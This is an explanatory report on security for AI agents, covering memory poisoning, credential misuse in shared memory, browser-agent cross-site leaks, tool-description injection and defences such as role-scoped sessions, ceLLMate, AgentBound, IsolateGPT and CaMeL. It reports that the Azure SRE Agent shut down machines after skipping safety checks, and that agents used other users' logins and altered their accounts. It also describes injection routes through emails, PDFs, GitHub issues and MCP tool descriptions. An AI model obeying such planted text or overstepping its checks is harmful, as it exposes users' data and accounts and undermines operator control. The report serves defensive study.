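Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured how long a planted instruction keeps working. They tested Nanobot, which loads a memory file into the system prompt of every session and also wakes every 30 minutes to carry out tasks listed in a second file. In 66 attack tasks, hostile text appeared once, in something like an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent write an instruction into one of the two files. Xu and colleagues then ran five new sessions with no attacker present. The table gives percentages of all attack tasks of each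 kind:

| Model | Saved as a scheduled task | Carried out in the fifth new session | Saved in memory | Carried out in the fifth new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The attacks barely weakened over time. For every model, the rate in the fifth session was within seven percentage points of the rate in the first, because the file had not changed. The memory figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the user's later requests always concerned the topic of the planted note. Scheduled tasks, by contrast, run regardless of what the user asks.

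GPT-5.4's low rates also depend on the attack. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents to plant false facts about the user, such as a preference for a brand, and tuned the wording to get them saved. GPT-5.4 saved more than 97% of these and GPT-5.5 more than 99%. When an assistant retrieved a false memory in a later session, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

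Warning a model about stored text helps mostly when the model is deciding what to save. Xu and colleagues tried general advice to be careful with stored text, permission to edit the memory files, and a label marking the files' contents as untrusted. The label cut overall attack success from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3. Nearly all the improvement came from the models saving fewer planted instructions, and most of those they did save still ran. Agents with permission to edit the files never removed or corrected a planted entry. Xu and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should control what one session can write for the next, for instance by quarantining new entries.

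The memory system also affects whether an attack in one session reaches later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, putting hostile text into one tool result in the first of a series of sessions. The attack affected at least one later session in 14.5% of runs with Mem0 and 45.7% with A-MEM. Tuning the text to each system raised the range to 30.1–71.0%. Graphiti saved the hostile text in some form in 98% of the untuned runs but returned it in only a third of later sessions, because its searches return short facts about relationships instead of whole records.

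Poisoned memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of what it did that includes the instruction. With A-MEM, in about 40% of the later sessions where the agent retrieved the untuned text, it retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry would not have removed the instruction from memory.

Even without an attacker, memory can carry a mistake from one session to another. Microsoft told its Azure SRE Agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Another time, the agent found a credential in a customer's code and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The credential was then in a store that nobody checks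 when replacing leaked keys.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure these problems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees an administrator's credential while debugging and reuses it days later in a production system. Benchmarks that clear the memory between tasks can't detect this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A good score in one session is also weak evidence of security in later ones. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable to delayed attacks, especially when the hostile text was in a reusable skill.

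### OpenClaw's three scopes

OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default. An operator who turns it on gets Docker containers with no network access unless they choose otherwise. The scope setting then decides which sessions share a container:

| Scope | Who shares a container | What this exposes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Nobody outside the session | Leftovers from earlier steps of the same session | A new container to start and set up for each session |
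| Agent (the default) | All sandboxed sessions of one agent | One user's leftover files and processes, to the next user | Fewer containers, but someone has to clean up between users |
| Shared | All sandboxed sessions of all agents | Every agent's working files, to any hijacked session | The fewest containers, but no separate container settings or mounts for each agent |

Giving each session its own container does little to separate users who share a session. By default, OpenClaw sends all direct messages to one main session, so one user's private messages are in the context when the agent answers another. Its documentation tells operators with several users to separate sessions by channel and sender. The default also weakens the "non-main" sandbox mode, which sandboxes every session except the main one. If an operator chooses that mode without changing the message setting, the tools the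 agent uses for people who send direct messages will usually run on the host.

Separate containers do not fully isolate sessions from each other. According to OpenClaw's *Trust model*, an agent running without a sandbox can by default read the transcripts of every session, including other users'. Sandboxing a session restricts what that session can read, but does not hide its transcript from agents outside the sandbox. Separate conversations also share the memory files in the agent's workspace.

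OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* describes a newer setting that lets an operator require a sandbox for everyone with a given role. Guests with different profiles then get separate containers and workspaces regardless of scope. If no sandbox is available, the session fails instead of running on the host.

OpenClaw treats everyone on one gateway as a single trusted group, so it does not offer these settings as protection between hostile users. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends giving customers who don't trust one another separate, complete copies of the software, each with its own process, files, credentials and messaging accounts. Customers then lose the convenience of a shared agent, and the tool that manages the copies is still experimental. The host's administrator can still read every customer's data, so customers who don't trust the administrator need separate machines.

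### Who is the agent acting for?

Many teams want one agent that everybody can use. In OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools. That may suit colleagues with equal access, but it is risky if a trainee and the finance director both use the invoice assistant. The trainee cannot make payments directly, but could ask the assistant to make one with the firm's authority, which would make the assistant a confused deputy. The trainee could also teach it a false rule about a supplier, which it might follow weeks later in a session with the director's permissions.

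Colleagues who share an agent can also expose one another's private information by accident. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a student who asks a laboratory's shared agent to remember an absence for a medical appointment. When another student asks who is free on Friday, the agent draws on that private information to answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that most language models are trained to talk with one person at a time and have no reliable way to track who may know what. It cites a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, despite explicit privacy instructions.

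Shared memory is more dangerous when it contains logins. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users and looked at the five notes an agent would retrieve for each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, these notes included another user's credential. Agents seldom used those credentials. One model used another user's login in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

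The danger rose sharply when So and colleagues replaced the user's login with another person's and labelled it as the user's record. Seven models then used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs, and each changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of its 35 runs. Some runs passed the benchmark's official check while using another user's access, so a firm that tests only whether tasks succeed would miss them.

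Naming each credential's owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. However, when the memory was accurate, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the names added. Much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner, so the harness needs to take the name from an authenticated login. Even when the names are correct, the model still receives the credential. Dividing the store by user was the only change to the store that prevented this. The survey of long-term memory security reports that, in another experiment, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership after retrieval also blocked disclosure between users. In both methods, software decides which entries the model receives.

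### Sessions shaped by the caller's role

Microsoft applies this idea to the whole session in Azure SRE Agent. Before the model starts reasoning, the platform uses the caller's role to decide which tools and MCP servers to provide, which resources the sandbox can reach, which memory the session can read or write, which credentials it can use and which actions need approval. There are four roles:

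- Readers can observe the agent but not direct it.
- Users can chat with it but not change behavior that others share.
- Operators can manage shared settings but not approve high-privilege actions.
- Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority to do so.

The environment may give a session fewer permissions than the caller has, but the agent may never add permissions the caller lacks, even if the agent's own service account has them. In the invoice example, a trainee's session would start without the tools for payments, email and changes to the ledger. This closes all four routes to write actions in the trainee's session, provided the bank add-on runs outside the harness. The routes remain open in the director's session because the director needs those tools.

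Role limits cannot prevent harm when an attacker hijacks a privileged session. If an administrator asks the agent to read a log containing hostile text, the attack starts with the administrator's authority. Less privileged people can also gain some influence over a privileged session if it loads notes they wrote. Microsoft's restriction on ordinary users prevents much of this influence, but operators can still change shared settings. Microsoft has published no attack tests of the role system. It acknowledges finding gaps in its controls more generally, including one that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different execution channel.

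### Can a sub-agent contain hostile text?

An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. The invoice assistant could give the supplier's PDF to a sub-agent that has no payment tool and can return only an amount, a date and an account number in fixed fields. The main agent would never read the PDF. Like a separate context for each tool call, this keeps hidden instructions from reaching the main agent but doesn't keep out a false account number.

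Anthropic recognizes the benefit of having sub-agents return structured facts but warns of a new risk. If the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than an ordinary tool result because it came from inside the system, an attacker who hijacks the sub-agent gains that trust. A free-text comment field would be enough to pass an instruction to the main agent. The harness should therefore treat the report as no more trustworthy than the PDF it came from.

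Some early evidence supports both halves of Anthropic's argument. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a small test with two robots. When one model call chose both robots' actions, text injected into one robot's observations affected the other in three of five runs. Using a separate call for each robot stopped the injection from spreading, but did not protect either robot from text injected into its own observations. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories corrupted 55% to 67% of their results when the agents had no defences. Poisoned entries from other agents or tools did more damage than those from users.

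### What is lost when nothing persists?

The simplest way to stop one session from affecting another is to delete everything when a session ends, as claude.ai does with the files of the code it runs. But a coding agent would then have to reinstall its packages each session, and an assistant would have to ask for the same preferences again.

*PiSAs* (2026) measured how memory affects a system where agents act for several users. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, memory raised task completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. Under the strictest privacy instructions, it also reduced the rate of improper disclosures in messages between agents from 9.9% to 6.4%. But some of the disclosures had just moved from messages to memory, because the agents were now reading from it instead of asking one another.

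Accurate memories can protect an agent. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), attacks made a Llama model use the wrong patient's identity 53% of the time when the researchers cleared its memory between attacks, but never when it kept a store of correct examples. Yang and colleagues found a weaker effect in a broader test, where about 50 sessions of harmless history reduced later attacks in all five memory systems but stopped them completely in only one.

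Agents also don't need write access to everything they remember. The firm could keep its approved payees and payment rules in a database that the invoice assistant can read but only the finance staff can change. Each session would then start with the facts it needs, and a hostile PDF could not get the assistant to change those facts for later sessions.

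## How is a browser session separated from the rest of the agent?

A web browser runs untrusted code from many websites and keeps each site's code away from the user's other pages. If a user has her bank, her email and an unfamiliar shop open in three tabs, the shop's code cannot read the other two. An agent working in the same browser has this protection too, but it can still read the bank balance in one tab and enter it in another.

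### What does a browser already isolate?

A web page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that a script from one origin cannot directly read data that belongs to a page from another. Browsers reinforce this rule with site isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes.

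Browsers also send each cookie only to the site that set it. The session cookie matters most because it is a bearer credential. After the clerk logs in with her password, and perhaps a code from her phone, anyone with a copy of the cookie can usually use her account without entering either, until the cookie expires or the site cancels it.

An agent can misuse the clerk's account without seeing her cookie, because the browser attaches the cookie to every request to that site, whether she or the agent clicked. Hiding cookies from the model therefore prevents one kind of theft but not this misuse. The cookies are also stored on disk in the browser's profile, the folder that holds a user's history, settings and logins. If the agent's shell runs under the same operating-system account as the browser, it may be able to copy them from there.

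Some browser protections assume that a person is present. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives several examples. Browsers allow certain operations, such as opening pop-ups, only after the user does something on the page. They also ask the user before a site uses the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. When an agent drives the browser, the model may have produced the click, and there may be no person reading the address bar.

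### How does an agent cross between sites?

A harness turns each page into text or a screenshot before the model reads it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* explains that this erases the boundaries between origins. A third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button arrive in the same form, and the model cannot reliably tell which one came from the site. Each page also stays in the context after the agent moves on, so the agent can read a policy number in one tab and type it into another. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read anything across origins. The same-origin policy has always let people copy and paste between sites, and the agent's typing looks much the same to the browser.

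Wang and colleagues measured how often this leaks data. They built imitations of ten kinds of private site, including banks, email services and pharmacies, and of five places where an attacker could post text or publish a form, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page the attacker could write to, where injected text asked for the private data. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

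Wang and colleagues tested two commercial browsers with built-in agents, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, running each of the 50 pairings three times per model. Across all the pairings, the manually written attacks succeeded in 61–67% of runs, depending on the browser and model. Against open-source agents, they also used software that repeatedly revised the attack, which doubled the success rate in one pairing from 42% to 84%. The pages were mostly synthetic, but saved copies of real pages gave success rates of 40–100% in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent.

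BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker when a page from one site appeared in a frame on another site's page. When asked to summarize the whole page and write the summary into a text box, it included private data from the frame every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a disclosure showing that this kind of attack worked on a released product, OpenAI's browser agent Operator. A user asked Operator to investigate an issue on GitHub, where anyone could post. Text injected into the issue led the agent to another site where the user was logged in. The agent took the user's private email address from that site and sent it to a site the attacker controlled. The attack relied on a logged-in session unrelated to the task and did not require a flaw in the browser.

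OpenAI's later browser, Atlas, came with safeguards against the risks of letting an agent access logged-in sites. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, these included a logged-out mode and a pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching.

### Browsing without the user's logins

In logged-out mode, the Atlas agent didn't use the browser's existing cookies and didn't log in to any account without the user's specific approval. This is strong protection against the Operator attack, because the second site would have shown the agent only what it shows any visitor. But the agent also couldn't do anything that needed an account, which ruled out much of what people want from it. OpenAI withdrew Atlas in July 2026 after ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). OpenAI planned to move some of the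 agent features to its desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, 2026, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*).

A separate profile is a compromise. It has its own cookies, so a user can log the agent in to one site without lending it every other account. If the user throws the profile away after each task, no login is left for a later attack to use, but the user has to log in again every time. OpenAI's current products offer both a separate browser and the user's own, as described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. A third option runs on remote computers, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes how it handles logins:

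| OpenAI option | Logins available to the agent | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser built into the desktop app | Only those the user makes in that browser | Cookies and logins, until the user clears them |
| Chrome extension | Those in the user's own Chrome profile | The user's profile, as before |
| Cloud browser | Only those the user makes in that browser | Cookies but no passwords, until the user clears them |

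OpenAI advises using the built-in browser first for public pages, and the extension for sites such as Gmail or internal tools that need the user's login.

A remote browser also helps if a hostile page exploits a flaw in the browser, because the page then reaches a remote machine instead of the one that holds the user's files. However, the user's live session cookies are on someone else's servers, where a thief could also steal them. A remote browser also doesn't separate the sites the user has logged in to inside it from each other, so the agent can still read one and write to another.

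Convenience is a reason to relax this separation. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its Chrome extension to the user's open tabs in October 2026. ChatGPT can read the tabs in Chat mode, and in Work mode it can also operate them, sending messages, filling in forms and downloading files on pages where the user is typically signed in. Chat mode is safer because it cannot operate the tabs, but it can still bring a hostile page and a private one into the same context.

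For the invoice assistant, a browser profile with no logins would close all four routes to the logged-in session, provided the bank add-on's code could not reach the clerk's own profile. But the assistant has to log in to the supplier's portal to look up orders, so the firm could give it a profile with only that login. The four routes would stay open, but they would lead to one account instead of everything the clerk has open.

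### Which sites may a task touch?

Google lets the Gemini agent in Chrome work in the user's browser but limits it to sites that the task needs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, Chrome is designed to withhold that frame from the model.

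The agent cannot add an origin without the gating function's approval, and the gating function does not receive untrusted web content, so injected text cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits model-generated URLs to known, public ones, because a made-up URL could contain private data.

These limits would stop a hijacked agent from opening an unrelated site where the user is logged in, as Operator did. They don't separate two sites that belong to the same task. If the clerk asks the agent to compare her email with the supplier's portal and then fill in a form on the portal, private messages can still end up in the form. Parker says that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, to see how the limits affected real tasks. Google Cloud describes the same limits on origins for companies that use Chrome's auto browse feature.

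Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of each proposed action, not unfiltered page content. This protects it from injection but also gives it less information to check the action against. If an invoice contained a false account number, the critic might well approve the payment because the user asked to pay the invoice.

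Wang and colleagues propose a finer control, SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to summaries and calculations. When the agent is about to write text labeled with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In BrowserOS, it reduced leaks in their benchmark to zero with no measurable loss in task success, and increased running time by 2.07–5.79%.

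However, the user has to confirm every legitimate transfer between sites, so an assistant that copies order numbers into a bank's website would ask constantly. SOPGuard also relies on the agent's own model to identify which pages new text came from. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the models' labels overlapped with human annotators' labels by at least 95.5% on average, but relying on them is still weaker than a check that involves no model.

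The alternative of detecting hostile pages worked poorly in tests by Wang and colleagues. None of the five detectors they tried had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of the hostile pages in each category but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones.

### Which steps stay with the user?

OpenAI and Anthropic give users more control over which sites the agent uses. MacStories reports that OpenAI's cloud browser asks before using a website unless the user changes the setting. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or allow all sites, which OpenAI discourages. They can also allow or block individual sites.

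Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension to the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the extension needs Chrome's debugger permission, which lets it click, type and take screenshots. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual approval mode, an automatic mode that asks less often but runs safety checks in the background, and a mode that skips approvals and has no automatic checks. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action.

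Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, it tries to pause and either get permission or hand the step to the user. The check for sensitive sites compares the site with a list, so text on a web page cannot make the agent skip it. The pause before purchases, payments and messages depends on Chrome recognizing that the action is consequential, and Parker says that Google is still working on edge cases.

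The password manager gives the model no direct access to stored passwords, and credential proxies do something similar for other kinds of secret. An injection therefore can't make the agent reveal a password for an attacker to use later on another computer. But once the login succeeds, the site sets a session cookie, and the agent can act in the account as freely as if it had typed the password itself. OpenAI's cloud browser has the same limit, because the agent continues in the open session after the user logs in.

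All of these steps take the user's time and attention, and an agent that needs confirmation cannot finish its work unattended. Willison objected that the main defence in Atlas seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully all the time. This is a fair criticism of any design that relies on the user watching, given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests. Handing a few steps to the user, such as the final payment, is more promising because the user is asked less often and has something specific to check.

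### ceLLMate: rules on web requests

Permissions set per site are coarse. If looking up an order and changing a supplier's bank details happen on the same origin, an agent with permission to write there can do both. ceLLMate, a sandbox that Meng and colleagues built for browser agents, can allow the lookup and forbid the change to bank details.

Such a rule is hard to apply to a browser agent's tools because they are clicks and keystrokes, which have no fixed meaning. A click at one position might open an email or delete it, depending on the page and the size of the screen. Rules on navigation are also easy to get around. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from going directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

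Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to the site's server before anything changes there. These requests do have a stable meaning. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one kind of request adds a login key to an account, whichever button set it off. ceLLMate therefore applies its rules to requests, in five steps:

1. The site's developers publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder".
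2. The developers, or another trusted party, write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. When the user sets a task, a language model predicts which sites it needs. It then selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each site and fills in values such as a $50 limit.
4. The user reviews the selection, corrects it if necessary and approves it.
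5. A Chrome extension checks each request from the agent's browser session against the approved policies and blocks those they don't permit.

The model in the third step receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page cannot influence its choice. The approved permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. Policies can also count requests, because without a counter an agent with a $50 limit could buy two carts at $49 each.

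Meng and colleagues tested the selection step with three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies in 94–100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of site. They did worse when they also had to fill in values, getting everything right in 81–97% of the relevant shopping tasks. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model selected permission to put it in the shopping cart. The user's review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it adds another approval prompt.

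Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's protection on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. Existing injections seldom hijacked current models, so the team wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. ceLLMate blocked all 12, including attempts to steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker's login key.

This is better evidence than a low attack rate against a particular model, because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacks. But the evidence is narrow, since the test covered one site and every attack needed an action that the policy forbade. ceLLMate doesn't examine the content of permitted actions or track where data came from, so an agent with permission to comment on an issue could still post private data in the comment.

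ceLLMate adds modest overhead. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory. The delay would be less noticeable in practice because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Adoption is the bigger obstacle, because every site needs a sitemap and someone has to update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations. Where a sitemap is incomplete, the user has only the protection the agent already had. ceLLMate also rejects tasks that don't name a site, and it does not cover WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates. The extension works only if no other extension interferes with its handling of requests, although a browser maker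 could avoid this by building the checks into the browser.

Sites could instead offer agents named tools, which would give each action a clear meaning from the start. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support for WebMCP, a proposed web standard for such tools. Each tool works only on the page that provides it. Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will make such a change soon.

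### What if the page changes before the click?

An agent looks at a page, waits for the model to choose an action, and then carries it out. The page may change during the wait. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an ad can load over the spot the agent has decided to click, so the click opens the ad. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The same race can occur with file paths, but a browser agent's wait is much longer, often 5 to 15 seconds. An attacker who controls the page can time a change to happen during the wait, without injecting any instructions.

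Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, and a different button appears where the agent is about to click.
- The data changes. For example, a ticket costs $500 when the agent checks it against a $600 limit and $700 when the agent buys it.
- Something expires, such as a one-time login code.

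All ten agents failed when data changed or something expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so they still clicked the right button after it moved. That doesn't help in the ticket example, where the agent clicks the right button but the price has changed.

The remedy is to check the page again just before the agent acts. Jiang and colleagues added software that records changes to the page's content and layout while the model is thinking. If anything relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one of the agents that had failed all 14 cases, running each case ten times, and the agent no longer failed any of them. Instructing the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference.

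The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and shortened the vulnerable period from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. It cannot eliminate this period, because browsers have no way to check a page and act on it as a single operation. It can also interrupt the agent over harmless changes, such as the advertisements that many pages constantly refresh.

Rules on requests help with part of this problem. If a changed page turns a harmless click into a forbidden request, ceLLMate blocks the request, whatever the button looked like. But if the click lands on another action that the policy permits, such as ordering a different item within the price limit, ceLLMate allows it. The two measures work well together because the recheck can catch the changed page, and the policy limits what can happen if the recheck misses it.

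## How are tools and extensions kept from reaching one another?

A sandbox around a whole agent protects the host but does not separate the tools inside it. Suppose the firm puts the invoice assistant's file reader, database tool, payment tool and bank add-on in one container. All four use the same disk, so the add-on can open whatever the file reader saves there. They may also share environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store keys in these variables, so the add-on could take the database key without calling the database tool. The descriptions and results of all four tools also go into one context, where text from one tool can change how the model uses the others.

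Tools that a reviewer might approve individually can also be dangerous together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned the code of 10,121 MCP servers offering 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Of 150 sampled reports that people checked by hand, 124 were confirmed in a sandbox. In one case study, combining a tool that writes files with one that runs them got around a restriction. In another, a browser tool's upload function disclosed a local file.

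### Isolating code and isolating text

Engineers can isolate a tool's code from other tools by running it in its own process, container or WebAssembly module, with its own files, variables and network destinations. They can isolate its text by giving the tool its own context or reducing its output to fixed fields, such as a date and an amount.

Putting a server in a container does not always stop it from affecting what the agent does through other servers. *AgentBound* tested a malicious server that told the time but whose description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the agent made through a different server. The container did not stop this attack because the time server never accessed the wallet itself.

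| What a hostile extension does | Effect of isolating code | Effect of isolating text |
|---|---|---|
| Its code reads another tool's key | Blocks it | None |
| Its text tells the model to misuse another tool | Limits what the other tool can reach | Blocks it, if no free text gets through |
| It supplies a false account number | None | None |

### IsolateGPT: one model and memory per application

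An early design that separates both code and text comes from Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*. They built it with GPT-4, when chatbots were beginning to support third-party apps. A central hub deals with the user, and each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and memory. The hub and the spokes communicate through operators, which are ordinary code with a fixed sequence of steps, so injected text cannot redirect them. A request passes through the system as follows:

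1. The hub receives the request, and a planning model chooses the app that should handle it.
2. The hub starts that app's spoke and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The spoke's own model plans the work and carries it out with the app.
4. If the spoke needs help from another app, it asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file from cloud storage.
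5. The hub supplies a format for the request and the reply. The operators drop messages that don't fit it, and the hub asks the user before passing a message on.
6. The second spoke does its part and replies through the hub, again with the user's permission.

The user also has to approve irreversible actions, such as sending an email. In one test, a user asked for the cheaper of two taxi rides, and one app contained an instruction for the model to add $10 to the other's fare. The attack worked when the apps shared a context, but it failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction reached only the model that served the malicious app.

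Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT and a version without isolation on 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, while with isolation 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning that the request was unexpected. Whether those attacks would succeed depends on the user, who may consider a rare request with a warning more carefully than Claude Code's users considered routine ones.

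Isolation slowed responses but did not make the answers worse. Both versions got every task right when the apps worked independently, and 95% when the apps had to collaborate. The added time was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. Requests that needed one app took an average of 39.2 seconds with isolation and 32.0 without it, while those that needed 10 to 13 apps took 126.7 and 58.0 seconds. These times exclude user decisions because the test granted every permission automatically. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

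IsolateGPT does not try to stop attacks within a single app, so a hostile email could still hijack the email app and misuse everything in the mailbox. Later researchers have developed the two halves of the design further, with AgentBound focusing on code and CaMeL on text.

### Permission manifests for MCP servers

Many MCP servers run as part of the agent's session on the user's machine and inherit all its access. *AgentBound* instead puts each server in a container that starts with no access, and attaches a manifest modelled on an Android app's permission list. The manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server runs, the user limits each capability to a specific folder, variable or web address. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

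Suppose an agent writes documentation for a software project using one server for files and another for web pages. The user lets the file server read the code and write only one README file, and lets the web server contact only one documentation site. A poisoned tool description then includes instructions to blank the code files and send their contents to an attacker. Even if the model follows them, the file server cannot overwrite the code and the web server cannot contact the attacker.

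In tests on malicious servers, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or network destinations beyond the server's permissions. It did not block attacks that stayed within those permissions, including the time server's redirected payments and a database injection through a flawed server that needed the database for its normal work.

*AgentBound* reports that a language model can write these manifests from a server's source code with 80.9% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from asking the maintainers of 96 servers, 74% of whom never replied, which left about 21 verdicts. In a more informative check of 48 servers by hand, the generated manifest exactly matched the human-written one for 28. Most of the errors in the rest were missing capabilities, which can stop a server from doing its job but do not expose anything.

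Even a correct manifest can grant broad access. Of the 296 popular servers for which the model wrote manifests, 83.1% needed to make network connections and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with both permissions can leak a private file if the user grants it a broad folder and lets it connect to any destination. One maintainer objected that permission to read environment variables should cover only those the server uses. AgentBound can limit access that narrowly, but the user has to choose the limits, and choose them again on each run if the folders keep changing.

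### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with hostile text by planning before any untrusted text arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes it as a version of Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools.

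For the October invoice, the program might find the PDF, use the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, look up the purchase order, and pay if the amounts match. The planning model never receives the PDF. Hidden text in the PDF cannot add a step that emails the firm's contracts to someone, because the program was complete before anything opened the file. At most, untrusted data can influence which existing branch the program takes.

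The PDF can still supply a false account number. To guard against this, CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The firm's policy could require that account numbers come from its list of approved payees.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a higher price. They tested systems in which a main agent delegates to others, with CaMeL running in every agent and its data policies turned off, so the results show the effect of separate planning alone. Each model faced 949 attacks:

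| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's planner has to write code without seeing the tool's output, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. Developers therefore have to document the exact format of every tool's results in advance, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did for their tests.

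Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero in the table may reflect the attacks in this benchmark, and *BrowseSafe++* found the same model far more vulnerable once attackers could revise their text. The newest models may therefore still benefit from CaMeL, because its protection against added steps does not depend on the wording of the attack.

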